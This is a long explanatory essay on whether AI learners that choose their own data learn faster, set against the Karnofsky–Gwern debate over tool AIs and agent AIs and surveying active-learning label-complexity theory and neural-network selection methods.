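# Do learners that choose their own data learn faster? Active learning, exploration and self-play compared with passive training

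## The claim that choosing one's own data is an advantage

Machine learning means fitting a computer program to data instead of writing its rules by hand. People usually gather the data beforehand, such as photographs with captions, records of games, or text from the web. A passive learner is a system that trains on data it had no part in choosing, while an active learner is one whose current knowledge determines which data it gets next.

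One person learning Italian plays a recorded course from start to finish, including forty minutes on numbers he already knows. Another spends the same hours with a teacher and asks about whatever she has just got wrong. Most people would expect her to learn faster.

A similar expectation about machines matters in the long-running debate over whether to build tool AIs or agents. A tool AI only outputs information, and people decide whether to act on it, while an agent takes actions in an environment to pursue an objective. Some researchers think tools are safer. But if agents learn faster because they pick their own data, developers have a reason to build them even where a tool would do the job, which makes a policy of building only tools harder to maintain.

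In supervised learning, a program receives pairs, each an input x with its correct output y, such as a photograph and the word "cat". It adjusts its internal numbers (its parameters) so that its guesses f(x) come closer to y. A loss function ℓ measures the error of each guess, and training lowers the average loss over all n pairs, (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ). Attaching the correct output to an input is called labelling, and it usually requires paying a person. Pretraining a language model follows the same procedure, except that the labels come from the text itself. The input is a passage and the correct output is the next word. Ordinarily, all the pairs exist before training starts, and the program's guesses don't affect what it sees later. An active learner can use the same procedure, but it picks which inputs people label next.

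A reinforcement learning agent learns from rewards rather than from correct answers. At each step it observes its situation and chooses an action using its policy, the rule for which action to take in each situation. The environment then returns a reward and a new situation. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected total r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, define a reinforcement learning algorithm as one that "learns to achieve a goal by trial and error". Because its actions affect which situations come up, an agent in training produces its own data, though not necessarily good data. The exception is offline reinforcement learning, which learns a policy from a fixed record of actions and rewards.

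### Karnofsky's proposal and Gwern's reply

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky (2012), then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained why he would not recommend the institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of superhuman AI. One of his objections was that the institute took it for granted that advanced AI would be an agent.

Karnofsky's counter-example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one but leaves the driving to the driver. In his scheme, a tool and an agent both start by calculating, from an existing data set, the action that would maximise some parameter. A tool then displays that action and its likely consequences, whereas an agent executes it. Programmers can leave out the execution wherever they can separate it from the calculation, which he thought was possible in nearly all modern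 software. He considered the result far safer than an agent and thought it should be the default picture of how general AI would work.

Karnofsky's scheme treats the data, D, as fixed. Critics had already objected that a system may need more data to score options well, and that collecting data is a kind of acting. Karnofsky answered that the tool could recommend collecting more data and give its reasons, and people would decide. He also allowed for a predetermined set of safe queries, and for dropping some of the human review once the tool had proved reliable in a given domain. So his tool can be an active learner, though it waits for a person's approval.

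Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Singularity Institute, argued in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* that a tool of this kind is neither simple to build nor the obvious default. Most software already acts without human approval. A computer reallocates its own memory, a car adjusts its fuel mix, and a trading program places orders in microseconds, because human advice in these cases isn't worth the effort of getting it. This argument is about how people use finished systems.

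Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* extended the dispute to training. It makes an economic argument close to Yudkowsky's, that users want results more than advice and that a trading program can never become more than twice as fast if a human overseer accounts for half of its delay. Gwern adds that agents will also be better at inference and learning, because algorithms that learn to select actions can also learn to select data points, computations and experiments. The economic argument alone leaves open the possibility that a tool could know as much as any agent and only be slower to use, but if Gwern is right about learning, the tool will also know less.

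Karnofsky later came to agree with his critics in part. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that he no longer thought the tool-agent distinction was a likely reason for experts' lack of concern about AI risk. His longer write-up, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*, adds a technical reason for the change, which is that reinforcement learning might make an effective agent much easier and faster to build than an effective tool. He still thought the tool approach might work, but he saw a greater risk that it would prove infeasible. This technical reason concerns how easy agents are to build rather than how fast they learn, and Karnofsky's revision neither strengthens nor weakens Gwern's second argument.

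Eleven years after Karnofsky's post, a contributor to the forum LessWrong opened a retrospective discussion, *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* One commenter credited Karnofsky with sort of foreseeing the boom in generative AI, but thought Gwern's prediction was winning in the end because the economic value of agents was leading people to turn text generators into them as fast as possible.

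Silver and Sutton are prominent advocates of the learning argument. They contend that human data in mathematics, coding and science is close to its limit as a source of improvement, and that any static procedure for generating data will fall behind a learner that keeps getting stronger. They point to AlphaProof, a theorem-proving system that started from around a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker. They also admit that earlier game-playing agents never moved from simulators with precisely defined rewards to open-ended reality. Silver has since founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, on the idea. It raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5.1 billion to build agents that learn in simulated environments instead of from human text, according to City AM's *Former Deepmind star lands $1.1bn backing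 for AI startup*. In September, Kahn (2026) reported in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that the company had recruited from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. So far, the funding is evidence of little beyond what investors believe.

### Where a learner can choose

Gwern's case rests on a long list of choices a learning system could make. While producing a single answer, a neural network can choose which parts of the input to focus on (attention), how long to compute and what to look up in an external memory. Someone or something must also choose the network's size and layout, the examples in each training batch and the size of each correction. The learner might also choose which unlabelled examples people should label, which experiments to run and, if it operates in an environment, which actions to take.

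Gwern treats all of these as one phenomenon ("It's actions all the way down"), but only labels, experiments and actions bring in new information, so the list is too broad to support a claim about data. Attention selects among data the network already has, and language models learn to do this by ordinary prediction of fixed text, with no agent involved. The search over network designs is typically done by a separate program or a team of engineers, not by the learner. Reordering a fixed dataset changes when and how often the network sees an example, but adds no information to the dataset.

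Several of his supporting cases come from statistics and computer science. A medical trial that checks its results as they arrive can often stop after a fraction of the patients a fixed-size trial would need. An experimental design that takes more samples of the quantities hardest to estimate can gain 50% or more over one that divides its samples evenly. If n customers each join one of n queues at random, the longest queue grows roughly as log n / log log n, but it grows only as log log n if each customer looks at two random queues and joins the shorter. Nearly all of the gain from having a choice of queues comes with the second queue.

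The value of an unlabelled photograph, unlike the length of a queue, can't be observed directly. A learner has to estimate how much it would gain from the label, using the same imperfect model that the label is supposed to improve.

Gwern argues that choosing data helps because most data points are redundant. Once a model predicts a common combination of features accurately, even infinitely many more samples of it will do little, while one sample from an unvisited region may change a great deal. Expert data also lacks examples of what to do after the worst mistakes, because experts avoid making them. His example is the ladder in the board game Go, a zigzag chase in which one player threatens capture move after move and the other escapes by a single step each time. Competent players see early who will win the chase and do not play out a hopeless one. A network trained only on human games has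 therefore hardly seen such positions, and its moves there can be garbage. An agent that has blundered into ladders during training has had the chance to learn the proper response.

Another of Gwern's Go examples weakens his case. He says a Go program trained on randomly generated boards would do far worse than one trained on positions from human games, because sensible positions are a tiny share of all possible ones. He means this as evidence for exploration that concentrates on good play, but it also shows how much choosing has already gone into an apparently passive dataset. The game records hold the results of generations of players exploring Go. A learner that picks its own data is often compared with one trained on data that skilled people picked, which is much harder to beat than one trained on random samples.

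Gwern concedes that systems that make all these choices are harder to implement and can need much more computation to train. Their sample efficiency, meaning how much they learn from each piece of data, "can be better or worse", because one part of the system may save data that another part uses up in learning how to choose. He calls reinforcement learning "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch", though the least bad way to learn to control something complex. These admissions are in tension with his earlier statement that an agent can get better results with less computation and less data. He still maintains that these systems have better asymptotic performance, meaning the level a system reaches when data and computing power are plentiful. But a system that eventually performs better can still take longer to reach a given lower level.

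### The superset argument

The most general form of the case is a short argument that Gwern labels a "trivial proof". It has three premises:

1. An agent that takes no actions besides communicating is a tool, so whatever a tool can do, some agent can do too.
2. Where actions are unhelpful, an agent can decline to act, and it then performs as well as the tool.
3. Where actions help, an agent can take them and perform better.

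It follows that an agent can always match a tool and will sometimes beat it. This is true of the best possible systems. Let V(π) be the performance of a system that follows policy π, and let T and A be the sets of policies available to a tool and an agent, respectively. Since A contains every policy in T, the highest value of V in A is at least as high as the highest value in T.

Training, however, does not hand anyone the best policy in a set. After a limited amount of data n, the agent falls short of the best policy in A by some amount e_A(n), and the tool falls short of the best in T by e_T(n). The agent's actual lead is then

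[best in A − best in T] − [e_A(n) − e_T(n)].

The superset argument shows that the first bracket is never negative, but it places no limit on the second. The second can easily be positive because A is the larger set and the agent must use part of its data to find out which of its extra options are useful. Whenever the second bracket is larger than the first, the tool does better than the agent.

Gwern covers this gap by assuming that the agent has "sufficient data" to learn to stop acting where acting is useless, and a "distant enough horizon" to make up for the reward it loses by exploring. Suppose that an agent loses 100 units of reward by exploring, and that what it discovers adds half a unit to every later decision. It breaks even after 200 decisions, so an agent with only 150 ahead of it would do better not to explore. Because the proof needs these assumptions, it doesn't settle whether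 a given agent beats a given tool. That depends on how much data there is and how long the system will be in use.

Learners that choose their own data sometimes do worse than learners given random data. *Parting with Illusions about Deep Active Learning* (2019) tested several selection methods on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small photographs in ten and a hundred categories, with total budgets of 2,000 and 4,000 labels. No method consistently beat picking photographs at random. One, which relies on disagreement within a group of networks, did marginally better when the networks learned from labelled photographs alone. When they also learned from the unlabelled ones, random picking gave the best results. *Active Learning on a Budget* (2022) offers an explanation, which is that a learner gains most from typical examples when it has few labels and from atypical ones when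 it has many. The popular rule of requesting labels for the examples the model is least sure of therefore suits only learners that already have many labels.

A sufficiently good agent could detect the harm and go back to random picking, as a defender of the superset argument might reply, but it would have to use some of its 2,000 labels to compare the two ways of picking. Developers could also set the rule in advance, but then people would have made the choice for the agent.

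Gwern acknowledges that a reader may accept the proof and still believe that agents and tools end up equally intelligent. Boaz Barak's *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* (2023) raises the related possibility that the vast majority of an agent's intelligence comes from a predictor that is not an agent.

### Five claims and four kinds of cost

The phrase "choosing its own data" covers at least five different claims, and evidence for one of them can be irrelevant to the others.

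| Claim | What the learner influences | Why it should help | Cost that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label savings | Which examples people label | Most examples repeat what the model already predicts well | Labels |
| Experiments | Which variable to set, and to what value | Observation alone may not separate cause from coincidence | Time and money |
| Exploration | Which unfamiliar situations it enters | No fixed dataset contains them | Interactions with the environment |
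| On-policy data | What it meets as a result of its own behaviour | Its mistakes lead to places a demonstrator never went | Interactions, and the demonstrator's time |
| Self-play | The opponents or problems that copies of it supply | Difficulty can rise along with skill | Compute |

Only some of these claims are about speed. If an experiment can settle a question that no amount of observation could, a passive learner will never reach the answer. Getting on-policy data (data generated by the behaviour of the system being trained) hardly involves choosing in the everyday sense, since a learner gets it just by acting, even clumsily, and seeing what happens. A learner can reduce the number of labels it needs without taking any action in the world beyond asking for them.

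Whether learners that choose their own data learn faster depends on what is measured: labels, interactions with the environment, compute (the amount of calculation), or time and money. A method can save a lot by one measure and little or nothing by another. Suppose a method selects 100,000 photographs from a pool of a million unlabelled ones, and they are as useful for training as 500,000 chosen at random. It needs only a fifth as many labels. But to select them, it had to run a model over the whole pool, and by the usual rule of thumb, running a network on an example takes about a third as much compute as training on it. The total compute is therefore equivalent to training on about 433,000 photographs, 13% less than random selection needs. If the method scores the pool twice, because it can select better after the first round, the total rises to about 767,000 and random selection uses less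 compute.

Researchers who train language models have begun to count the compute used to select data. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) adds it to the compute used for training and simulates which selection method performs best for a given total. With a small budget, simple word matching can beat more sophisticated methods. With a medium budget, it can be better to score each text by how poorly a language model predicts it. Methods that calculate each example's effect on the model's parameters are worthwhile only when training takes much more compute than selection, for instance when a small model selects the data for a much larger one. *Computational Budget Should Be Considered in Data Selection* (2025) presents a procedure that chooses which data to process, and how much, within a fixed budget. The survey *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026) gives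 the heuristic that compute-intensive selection is justified only when its compute can be spread over enough later training.

AlphaProof shows the opposite trade-off. It needed only about a hundred thousand human proofs, but it had to generate a thousand times as many of its own. This was feasible because a proof checker takes little compute and doesn't wear out. A robot would wear out long before it finished a hundred million attempts at gripping a cup, so the same ratio of human to self-generated data wouldn't work for it.

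Active learning can also take more clock time, even when it needs fewer labels, because the choice of which examples to label next depends on the earlier labels. A company can send 10,000 photographs to a hundred labellers at once and have them all back the next day. An active learner that needs only 2,000 labels, but gets them in twenty one-day rounds with retraining in between, takes almost three weeks.

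## How many labels a learner can save by choosing examples: the theory

A learner's label complexity is the number of labels it needs to reach a given error. Theorists have studied it since at least 1994, mostly for binary classifiers. Usually, the active learner starts with a large pool of unlabelled examples, which don't count towards the total, and sees each label before requesting the next. A passive learner gets labels for a random sample. The saving from active learning ranges from more than 99% of the labels to very little, even in problems simple enough to work out on paper.

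### Searching for a limit

Suppose a glue holds at every temperature below some limit and fails at every temperature above it. The manufacturer doesn't know the limit, but it knows the temperatures at which customers use the glue and can test the glue at any of them. It wants to predict correctly whether the glue will hold in all but 0.1% of uses.

A passive learner tests m temperatures picked at random from the customers' records. It then places its estimate anywhere between the hottest test that the glue survived and the coolest that it failed. Let ε be the error it will tolerate, here 0.001. The estimate can be off by more than ε only if no test fell in the stretch just below the true limit that contains a share ε of all uses, or none fell in the matching stretch just above. Each stretch goes untested with probability (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm), so the chance of a bad estimate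 is at most 2e^(−εm). To bring that down to 5%, the learner needs

m = ln(2/0.05)/0.001 ≈ 3,700 tests.

A cleverer rule for placing the estimate would lower the number somewhat, but for any passive learner it grows in proportion to 1/ε.

An active learner can take the same 3,700 temperatures, sort them and test the middle one. If the glue fails there, it would also fail at every higher temperature, so half of the pool needs no testing. The learner then tests the middle of what remains, and so on. The limit can lie in any of 3,701 places, and 12 tests are enough to find it because they can distinguish 2¹² = 4,096. The active learner then knows as much as the passive learner does after testing all 3,700. To reach an error of 0.01%, the passive learner needs about 37,000 tests and the active learner needs 16.

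### Searching for a narrow band

*Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* (Dasgupta, 2005) starts from this kind of problem and shows that a small change can remove nearly all of the saving. Its counterexample uses straight lines that divide points on a circle, but the glue example can illustrate the same point. Suppose the glue fails only within one narrow band of temperatures and holds both above and below it. The temperature range contains 1,000 such bands, each with 0.1% of the uses, and any of them might be the bad one. The tolerated error is slightly under 0.1%, so the learner has to find the bad band.

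Now a test in which the glue holds rules out only one band. To have a 95% chance of finding the bad band, an active learner needs about 950 tests and a passive learner about 3,000, because random tests often land in bands that have already been checked. Choosing saves about two-thirds of the tests, and would save the same proportion with 10,000 narrower bands. In the search for a limit, choosing saved 99.7% of the tests, and that proportion grew as the tolerated error shrank.

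The problem is much easier if the learner already knows one temperature at which the glue fails. If a customer reports a failure at 40 degrees, for example, the band must include 40, and the learner only has to find its two edges. Each edge is a limit like the earlier one, so two binary searches over a pool of about 8,800 temperatures find both in fewer than 30 tests, with a total error below 0.1%.

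Without such a report, Dasgupta's procedure tests at random until it has seen at least one failure and one success, and then runs the binary searches. The random stage takes on the order of 1/i tests, where i is the share of uses with the rarer outcome. If a band covers 10% of uses, 29 random tests have a 95% chance of hitting it. If it covers 1%, the same chance requires 299 tests. The label complexity of the same problem can therefore range from about log(1/ε) to about 1/ε, depending on i, which the learner doesn't know at the start. People who train classifiers for rare categories sometimes avoid the random search by giving the learner a few known positive examples, which they call seeding.

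Rare outcomes cause the same problem for functions whose output is a number. *Robust Regression of General ReLUs with Queries* (2026) studies functions that are zero up to a boundary and rise in a straight line beyond it. If non-zero outputs have frequency p and the inputs have d dimensions, a learner restricted to a pool needs roughly d/p labels, because it has to find about d non-zero examples. A learner that can make up its own inputs needs fewer, because it can try extreme inputs that the pool lacks, but this only helps if someone can label them. A laboratory can test glue at whatever temperature the learner picks, for example, but a person may be unable to label an invented image.

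A larger pool can also help. Dasgupta adds to his circle a tiny proportion τ of other points, placed so that every line under consideration divides them in half. Binary search on these extra points shows roughly where the line runs, which gives the learner one positive and one negative point on the original circle. The number of labels falls back to about log(1/ε), but the learner must search on the order of 1/τ unlabelled points to find the helpful ones, so it needs a pool of millions if they are one in a million.

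### Measuring how much a query can rule out

Dasgupta's splitting index turns these examples into a general measure. The distance between two classifiers is the probability that they disagree about a random example. The learner can't be sure of reaching its target while two classifiers more than ε apart both fit all the labels so far, so it needs queries that separate such pairs. A query ρ-splits a set of pairs if it eliminates at least a fraction ρ of them whichever label comes back. The splitting index is the largest ρ for which any set of remaining pairs is ρ-split by a reasonable share τ of examples.

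If the index is no higher than ρ, any active learner needs at least 1/ρ labels for some targets, unless it has more than 1/τ unlabelled examples to search through. If the index is at least ρ, about d/ρ labels are enough, ignoring logarithmic factors, where d is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a class of classifiers is. The VC dimension is the largest number of examples that the class can label in every possible combination, which is 1 for limits and 2 for bands.

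For limits, ρ is 1/2, because a well-placed test always eliminates at least half of the pairs. For the thousand narrow bands, ρ is about 0.001, because if we pair the hypothesis "the glue never fails" with each of the thousand alternatives, a test in which the glue holds eliminates only one pair. ρ is never much below ε, and at that level the bound is the same as for ordinary passive learning.

The most encouraging case is a flat boundary through the centre of a sphere, with the data spread evenly over the surface. There ρ is 1/8 in any number of dimensions d. To reach an error of ε, an active learner needs on the order of d log(d/ε) labels, compared with d/ε for a passive one. In ten dimensions, with an error of 0.1%, that is about 92 labels compared with 10,000, ignoring constant factors. But if the boundary doesn't have to pass through the centre, it can cut off a tiny slice anywhere on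 the surface, and the problem of the narrow bands returns, even in two dimensions.

*Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (Hanneke and Yang, 2014) proposes a simpler measure, the star number. It is the size of the largest set of examples such that, for each one, some classifier in the class disagrees with a fixed central classifier on that example and agrees with it on all the others. For limits the star number is 2, with one example on each side. A third example would share a side with one of the others, and moving the limit past the farther one would also change the prediction for the nearer one. For bands the star number is infinite, because a narrow enough band can contain any one example and miss the others.

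| Classifiers | Star number | Labels needed in the worst case, without noise |
|---|---|---|
| A limit on a line | 2 | Grows as log(1/ε) |
| Bands that cover at least a fraction w of the line | About 2/w | Grows as log(1/ε), with a larger multiplier for small w |
| Bands of any width | Infinite | At least about 1/ε |
| Flat boundaries in two or more dimensions | Infinite | At least about 1/ε |
| Rectangles aligned with the axes | Infinite | At least about 1/ε |

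Most classes of practical interest have an infinite star number. Hanneke and Yang also prove that nearly all of the earlier complexity measures equal the star number when each is evaluated on its least favourable data distribution. *Towards Fundamental Limits for Active Multi-distribution Learning* (2025) still uses the star number, s, in its bound for learning one classifier that works on k data distributions at once. The bound is proportional to s(d + k) ln(1/ε).

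The star number describes the worst case, and real data may require far fewer labels. If we know that every failing band covers at least a tenth of the range, the star number is 20 to 22 instead of infinite.

### Finding a good classifier and verifying it

The figure of 950 tests for the narrow bands includes both the tests needed to find a good classifier and those needed to be sure that it is good. If the glue in fact never fails, a learner that predicts "never fails" until it sees a failure is right before it runs any tests. It still needs about 950 tests to be 95% sure that none of the thousand bands is bad.

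Now suppose there is a bad band that covers 1% of uses. The learner will probably hit it within 299 random tests and can then find the edges by binary search. Cutting the error to a tenth adds only a few tests to each binary search, while a passive learner needs ten times as many labels. So for any fixed band, the number of labels eventually grows only as log(1/ε). The worst-case bound of 1/ε is also correct, because it allows the band to get narrower as ε shrinks.

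*Activized Learning* (2012) proves that, without noise and for any class with a finite VC dimension, a procedure can turn any passive learning algorithm into an active one that needs fewer labels once the tolerated error is small enough. This holds for every target and data distribution except trivial ones. How small the error must be depends on the target, so a learner may be well past that point without being able to tell.

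Hanneke, Karbasi and colleagues (2024) study learning curves of this kind in *Universal Rates for Active Learning*. A class is learnable at a universal rate R if, for every target and distribution, the error after n labels is at most C·R(cn), where the constants C and c may differ from one distribution to another. In the traditional worst-case analysis, the constants must be the same for all distributions. Universal rates describe how fast a learner improves in the long run on its particular problem, but the learner can't use them to decide when to stop because nobody knows C and c for that problem.

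This may not matter to a developer with a fixed labelling budget, because the money runs out at the same point either way, but it matters to one who has to certify the result. If there is only one limit, certifying it needs no extra tests, since the search ends only when it has narrowed the limit down to the gap between two neighbouring temperatures in the pool. But if the glue also fails in a narrow band at low temperatures, the binary search will probably never test there. A check that doesn't assume a single limit, such as testing at random temperatures, takes about 3,000 tests without a wrong prediction to show with 95% confidence that the error is below 0.1%, compared with 12 tests for the search itself.

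### What wrong and unpredictable labels cost

Binary search also fails easily when labels can be wrong. If each of the 12 tests has a 5% chance of giving a misleading result, there is a 46% chance that at least one does. A misleading result in the first test makes the learner spend all its remaining tests in the wrong half of the pool.

A learner can correct for a steady, moderate rate of wrong labels without too many extra labels. If the chance of a wrong label is at most β for every example, Hanneke and Yang's bounds on the number of labels increase by a factor of roughly 1/(1 − 2β)², which is about 1.2 at 5% and 25 at 40%. For classes with a finite star number, the bounds still grow logarithmically, up to extra logarithmic factors. Requesting the same example's label twice gives no new information, so their learner requests labels for several similar examples and uses the majority label.

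Labels that are close to a coin toss are a bigger problem. Let ν be the error of the best classifier in the class, which is above zero if the labels are noisy or no classifier in the class fits the truth exactly. ε is now the tolerated error in excess of ν. Theorists call the setting agnostic when they assume nothing about where the errors come from.

Suppose that a tenth of all uses fall in a range of temperatures where the glue fails either 55% or 45% of the time, and that the outcome of every other use is certain. The learner only has to find out which of the two rates is right. The best possible error is just under 5%, and choosing the wrong rate adds 10 percentage points of error within the range, or 1 percentage point overall. Telling the two rates apart with 95% confidence takes about 270 tests within the range. An active learner can do all of its tests there, but only one in ten of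 a passive learner's random tests lands there, so the passive learner needs about 2,700.

In general, a learner needs on the order of 1/γ² labels to tell whether the label probabilities are ½ + γ or ½ − γ. The uncertain range has a mass of about 2ν, so a wrong guess adds an error ε of about 4νγ. Substituting γ = ε/(4ν) into 1/γ² shows that the active learner needs on the order of ν²/ε² labels. The passive learner needs about 1/(2ν) times as many, or on the order of ν/ε².

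Kääriäinen proved in 2006 that any active learner needs at least on the order of ν²/ε² labels in the worst case. *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning* (2023) credits the fuller bound, dν²/ε², to Kääriäinen and to Beygelzimer and colleagues. For a fixed ν, halving ε quadruples the number of labels, as it does for a passive learner. Choosing examples therefore no longer gives an exponential saving, and can at best divide the number of labels a passive learner needs by a constant.

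After m labels, a passive learner's excess error is at least of order √(νd/m) + d/m, so reaching excess error ε requires roughly dν/ε² + d/ε labels. *On Agnostic PAC Learning in the Small Error Regime* (Asilis, Høgsgaard and Velegkas, 2025) matches the error bound when ν is about as small as d/m, with a learner whose error may include about twice ν.

### The A² algorithm and the disagreement coefficient

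For an active learner to get near the lower bound, it has to avoid discarding a good classifier because of a few wrong labels. The first algorithm that could do this under arbitrary noise was A², short for "agnostic active", which Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford (2006) presented in *Agnostic Active Learning*. It works in rounds:

1. It keeps a set of candidate classifiers and finds the examples on which at least two of them disagree.
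2. It requests labels for a random sample of those examples only.
3. From these labels it works out a range that very probably contains each candidate's error.
4. It drops a candidate only if the bottom of its range is above the top of another's.
5. It repeats the process with the remaining candidates, which disagree about fewer examples.

The algorithm doesn't request labels outside the region of disagreement, because they couldn't change the ranking of the candidates. How many labels this saves depends on how fast the region shrinks, which the disagreement coefficient θ measures. To calculate θ, one finds the share of examples on which at least two classifiers within a distance r of the best one disagree, and divides that share by r. θ is the largest value of this ratio over all r above some minimum, typically about ν + ε.

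For limits, the classifiers within r of the best one disagree only in a stretch of mass r on either side of it, so θ is 2. For bands, suppose the best classifier is "never fails". Every band of mass r is within r of it, and these bands together cover the whole range, so the share is 1 for every r and θ is about 1/(ν + ε).

Earlier analyses put the number of labels at about θ·d·(ν²/ε² + 1), where θ is the disagreement coefficient and ν is the best error. When θ is close to 1/ν, this is about dν/ε², no better than for a passive learner. With ν at 5%, labeling only examples in the region of disagreement seemed to save a factor of 20, but θ could cancel the whole saving. Katz-Samuels, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Improved Algorithms for Agnostic Pool-based Active Classification*, pointed out that only worst-case lower bounds justified the coefficient, so better algorithms might exist. Most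 existing algorithms sampled uniformly from the region of disagreement, although some examples in it are more useful than others.

Hanneke and Yang had by then removed the coefficient from the leading term under an extra assumption, which allows noisy labels but requires the class to contain the best possible classifier of any kind. Their learner also estimates how noisy the labels are in each part of the data, so that it doesn't request most of its labels where they are nearly random. They found large savings where the labels become gradually less certain towards the boundary. In one such case, a passive learner needs on the order of 1/ε^1.5 labels and an active one only 1/ε, whatever the star number. At an error of 0.1%, and ignoring constants, this is about 32,000 labels compared with 1,000. It was still unknown whether every class would benefit without the extra assumption.

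### Hanneke's theorem of 2025

*Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better than Passive Learning* (Hanneke, 2025) shows that, in the agnostic setting, the leading term of the optimal number of labels is smaller for active learning than for passive learning for every class. It is smaller by a factor proportional to ν, the error rate of the best classifier in the class. The disagreement coefficient no longer appears in that term, so even bands and flat boundaries benefit.

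With a best error of 5%, the leading term is about one-twentieth of the passive one, times an unspecified constant. In the glue example, the active learner needed a tenth as many labels as the passive one. With a best error of 30%, the leading term is about a third of the passive one, again times a constant. A lower best error makes this reduction larger, but it also makes the leading term a smaller part of the total.

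The leading term dominates as ε approaches zero with ν fixed. Hanneke and Yang's lower bound also has a second term, the smaller of s and 1/ε, which no algorithm can avoid. When the star number s is infinite, this term is 1/ε, which is larger than ν²/ε² whenever ν is below √ε. The table below adds both terms for ν = 5%, d = 1 and an infinite star number, ignoring constants and logarithms, so its last column is a rough ceiling on what choosing examples can save in the worst case.

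| Excess error ε | Passive: ν/ε² + 1/ε | Active, at least: ν²/ε² + 1/ε | Largest saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 600 | 125 | 4.8 times |
| 0.1% | 51,000 | 3,500 | 15 times |
| 0.01% | 5,010,000 | 260,000 | 19 times |

The first row applies to a developer who would accept a total error of 6% when the best possible is 5%. A learner can get the full factor of 20 only at an accuracy that takes hundreds of thousands of labels to reach.

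These results cover only the number of labels, not the computation needed to choose them. Dasgupta called his general algorithm "hopelessly intractable" because it keeps a list of classifiers that covers the whole class. For a VC dimension of 10 and an error of 0.1%, the bound on the length of that list is above 10⁵⁰. *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning* gives a method whose number of queries is within a factor of order log|H| of the fewest possible, where |H| is the number of classifiers. It also shows that doing better than some constant times log|H| is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm can do it efficiently in general. Hanneke and Yang also assume an unlimited supply of unlabelled examples and expect their methods to use a great many. The algorithms that come closest to the lower bounds are therefore far from practical for large neural networks, where the measured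 savings have been less dependable.

Changing what counts as success gets around some of these limits. *Exponential Savings in Agnostic Active Learning* (2021) shows that when the true rule is outside the class, a learner can need about 1/ε² labels even with only two candidate classifiers. It then lets the classifier answer "don't know" for a penalty slightly below the expected error of a coin toss, such as 0.49 of an error, which restores the exponential saving. The learner no longer has to find out whether the glue fails 50.1% or 49.9% of the time at a given temperature, because it can decline to predict with almost no extra penalty. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) presents what it describes as the first computationally efficient algorithm to achieve such savings without assuming low noise. It also shows that learners that request a label whenever they can't tell which answer is more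 likely can keep requesting labels in regions where either answer is nearly as good as the other, and neglect regions where a mistake would add much more error.

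## Why the savings shrink with neural networks

The algorithms with the strongest guarantees work by ruling out classifiers. Once the glue has failed at 60 degrees, the limit can't be above 60. But a large neural network can fit almost any set of labels, so learning that one photograph shows a cat doesn't strictly rule out any label for the next one. *Interactive Machine Learning* proves bounds on the number of labels that neural networks need, and exponential savings for networks that can decline to answer. However, the methods used on real photographs and text are mostly rules of thumb for guessing which labels would help.

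### One round of active learning

In pool-based active learning, the learner picks from a fixed collection of unlabelled examples. Munjal, Hayat and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust and Reproducible Active Learning Using Neural Networks*, compared several ways of picking on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Each round had four steps:

1. Train a network on the photographs that already have labels, at first a random 10%.
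2. Run the network on the unlabelled photographs and give each one a score.
3. Request labels for the highest-scoring photographs, usually another 10% of the total.
4. Reset the network to random values and train it again on everything labelled so far.

After three rounds, 40% of the photographs have labels. In experiments like this one, the labels already exist, and the researchers hide each one until the learner selects that photograph. Retraining on 10%, 20%, 30% and then 40% of the photographs takes 2.5 times as much compute as training once on 40%, if the number of passes over the data stays the same.

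The simplest scores measure uncertainty. If the network gives category j a probability pⱼ, the entropy of its prediction is −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ. A prediction of 50% cat and 50% dog has an entropy of 0.69, and one of 95% cat and 5% dog has 0.20, so the learner would request the label of the 50–50 photograph. Margin sampling uses the gap between the two highest probabilities instead.

A 50–50 prediction can mean that the network was trained on too few cats and dogs, or that the photograph is too blurred for anyone to tell. The label is worth much only in the first case. Scores based on expected information gain are meant to separate the two. The best known is BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement), which runs the network on the same photograph several times with different random parts switched off. Its score is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the separate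 predictions. If every run gives 50–50, the score is 0.69 − 0.69 = 0. If half the runs give a cat with probability 1 and the other half give a dog with probability 1, the average is still 50–50, but the score is 0.69 − 0 = 0.69.

Diversity scores measure how much a photograph differs from those already labelled, without using its predicted category. Coreset selection uses the network's internal numbers to represent each photograph as a point, then picks points so that no photograph is far from a labelled one. Another method, VAAL, trains a separate network to tell labelled photographs from unlabelled ones and picks those that look least like the labelled set.

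### How the scores fail

All of these scores are unreliable at the start, when the network has been trained on few labels. This is called the cold-start problem. A network that was never trained on giraffes may confidently classify one as a horse. The photograph will then get a low uncertainty score and won't be chosen for labeling, even though its label would be the most useful.

Rauch, Wirth and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Active Learning*, measured how much a better first batch helps on ten text classification tasks with seven pretrained language models, five of them large. Each model converted every text into a list of numbers (an embedding) once, and the active learner trained only a small classifier on the embeddings. TypiClust, which groups similar texts and takes a typical one from each group, usually gave a better first batch than random picking if the batch had fewer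 than about 300 texts. Coreset selection gave a worse first batch than random picking. TypiClust's advantage usually disappeared within the first 5 to 10 of the 20 rounds that followed. *Enhancing Active Learning Performance with Initial Data Selection Based on Foundation Models* (2026) also picks the first batch by clustering the features of a large pretrained model.

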